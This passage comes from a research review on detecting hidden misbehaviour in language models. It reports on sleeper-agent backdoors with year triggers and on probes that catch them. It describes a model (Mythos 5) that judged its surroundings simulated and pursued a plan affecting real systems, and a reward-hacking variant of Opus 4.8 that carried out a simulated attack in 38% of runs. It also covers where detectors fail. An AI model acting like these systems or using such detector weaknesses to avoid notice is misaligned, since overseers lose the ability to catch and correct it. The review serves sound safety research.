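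The detectors were less reliable than their overall averages suggest. They did best on arithmetic. For Llama, every detector averaged below 0.8 on the other subjects, and many were close to chance. Combining detectors may not help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. For example, the results of two common scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97.

The best detector did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. No monitor that checks answers could flag these cases. The detector may have recognised that the model was using a different method, which would be encouraging because it is what ARC hopes for. But it may instead have recognised that the new names belonged to the group that calls for the faulty rule, and then the result would be weak evidence that it can detect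 a change in method. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and better tests.

### Probes and planted failures

A more direct approach is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to recognise a specific property in a model's activations. Unlike an anomaly detector, a probe needs labelled examples both with and without that property.

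The best-known success came from Anthropic in 2024. Hubinger and colleagues had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted the sleeper agents' misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although their training included no examples of either the trigger or the misbehaviour. A year in a prompt looks ordinary, so a detector that examined only the input would have had little evidence of a problem.

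Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe for their models, using common misconceptions and correct statements as the labelled examples. It distinguished the two ways of answering much less well than the original probe had detected sleeper agents. The models follow a faulty rule rather than deceiving, so there may have been no signal of dishonesty to find.

Newer tools have produced only weak evidence about real incidents. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool, which looks for activations associated with particular words, found signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. This second signal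 would be nearly useless as an alarm, because it is only 1.4 times as common in the suspicious cases and so hardly changes the odds. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive and warns that the translation tool can produce fabricated content.

Planted failures are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A sleeper agent's training examples divide cleanly into those with the trigger and those without, so training rewards it for representing the trigger strongly and acting on it every time. Mythos 5 had no such trigger. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% over the next 180 actions and later to almost zero. A probe trained on a sudden change between two states may not detect a gradual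 change like this, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

ARC anticipated this weakness. It recommended planted triggers as a clean first test but called them much more artificial than the distinctions that matter. It also proposed testing detectors on differences that arise naturally. For example, a language model may have a character in a story say something false either because the model doesn't know the truth or because it infers that the character would lie.

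Researchers can also let misbehaviour develop without specifying it. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. Because its training encouraged cheating in general and contained no trigger, the variant would be a more realistic test for probes and mechanistic detectors than a sleeper agent.
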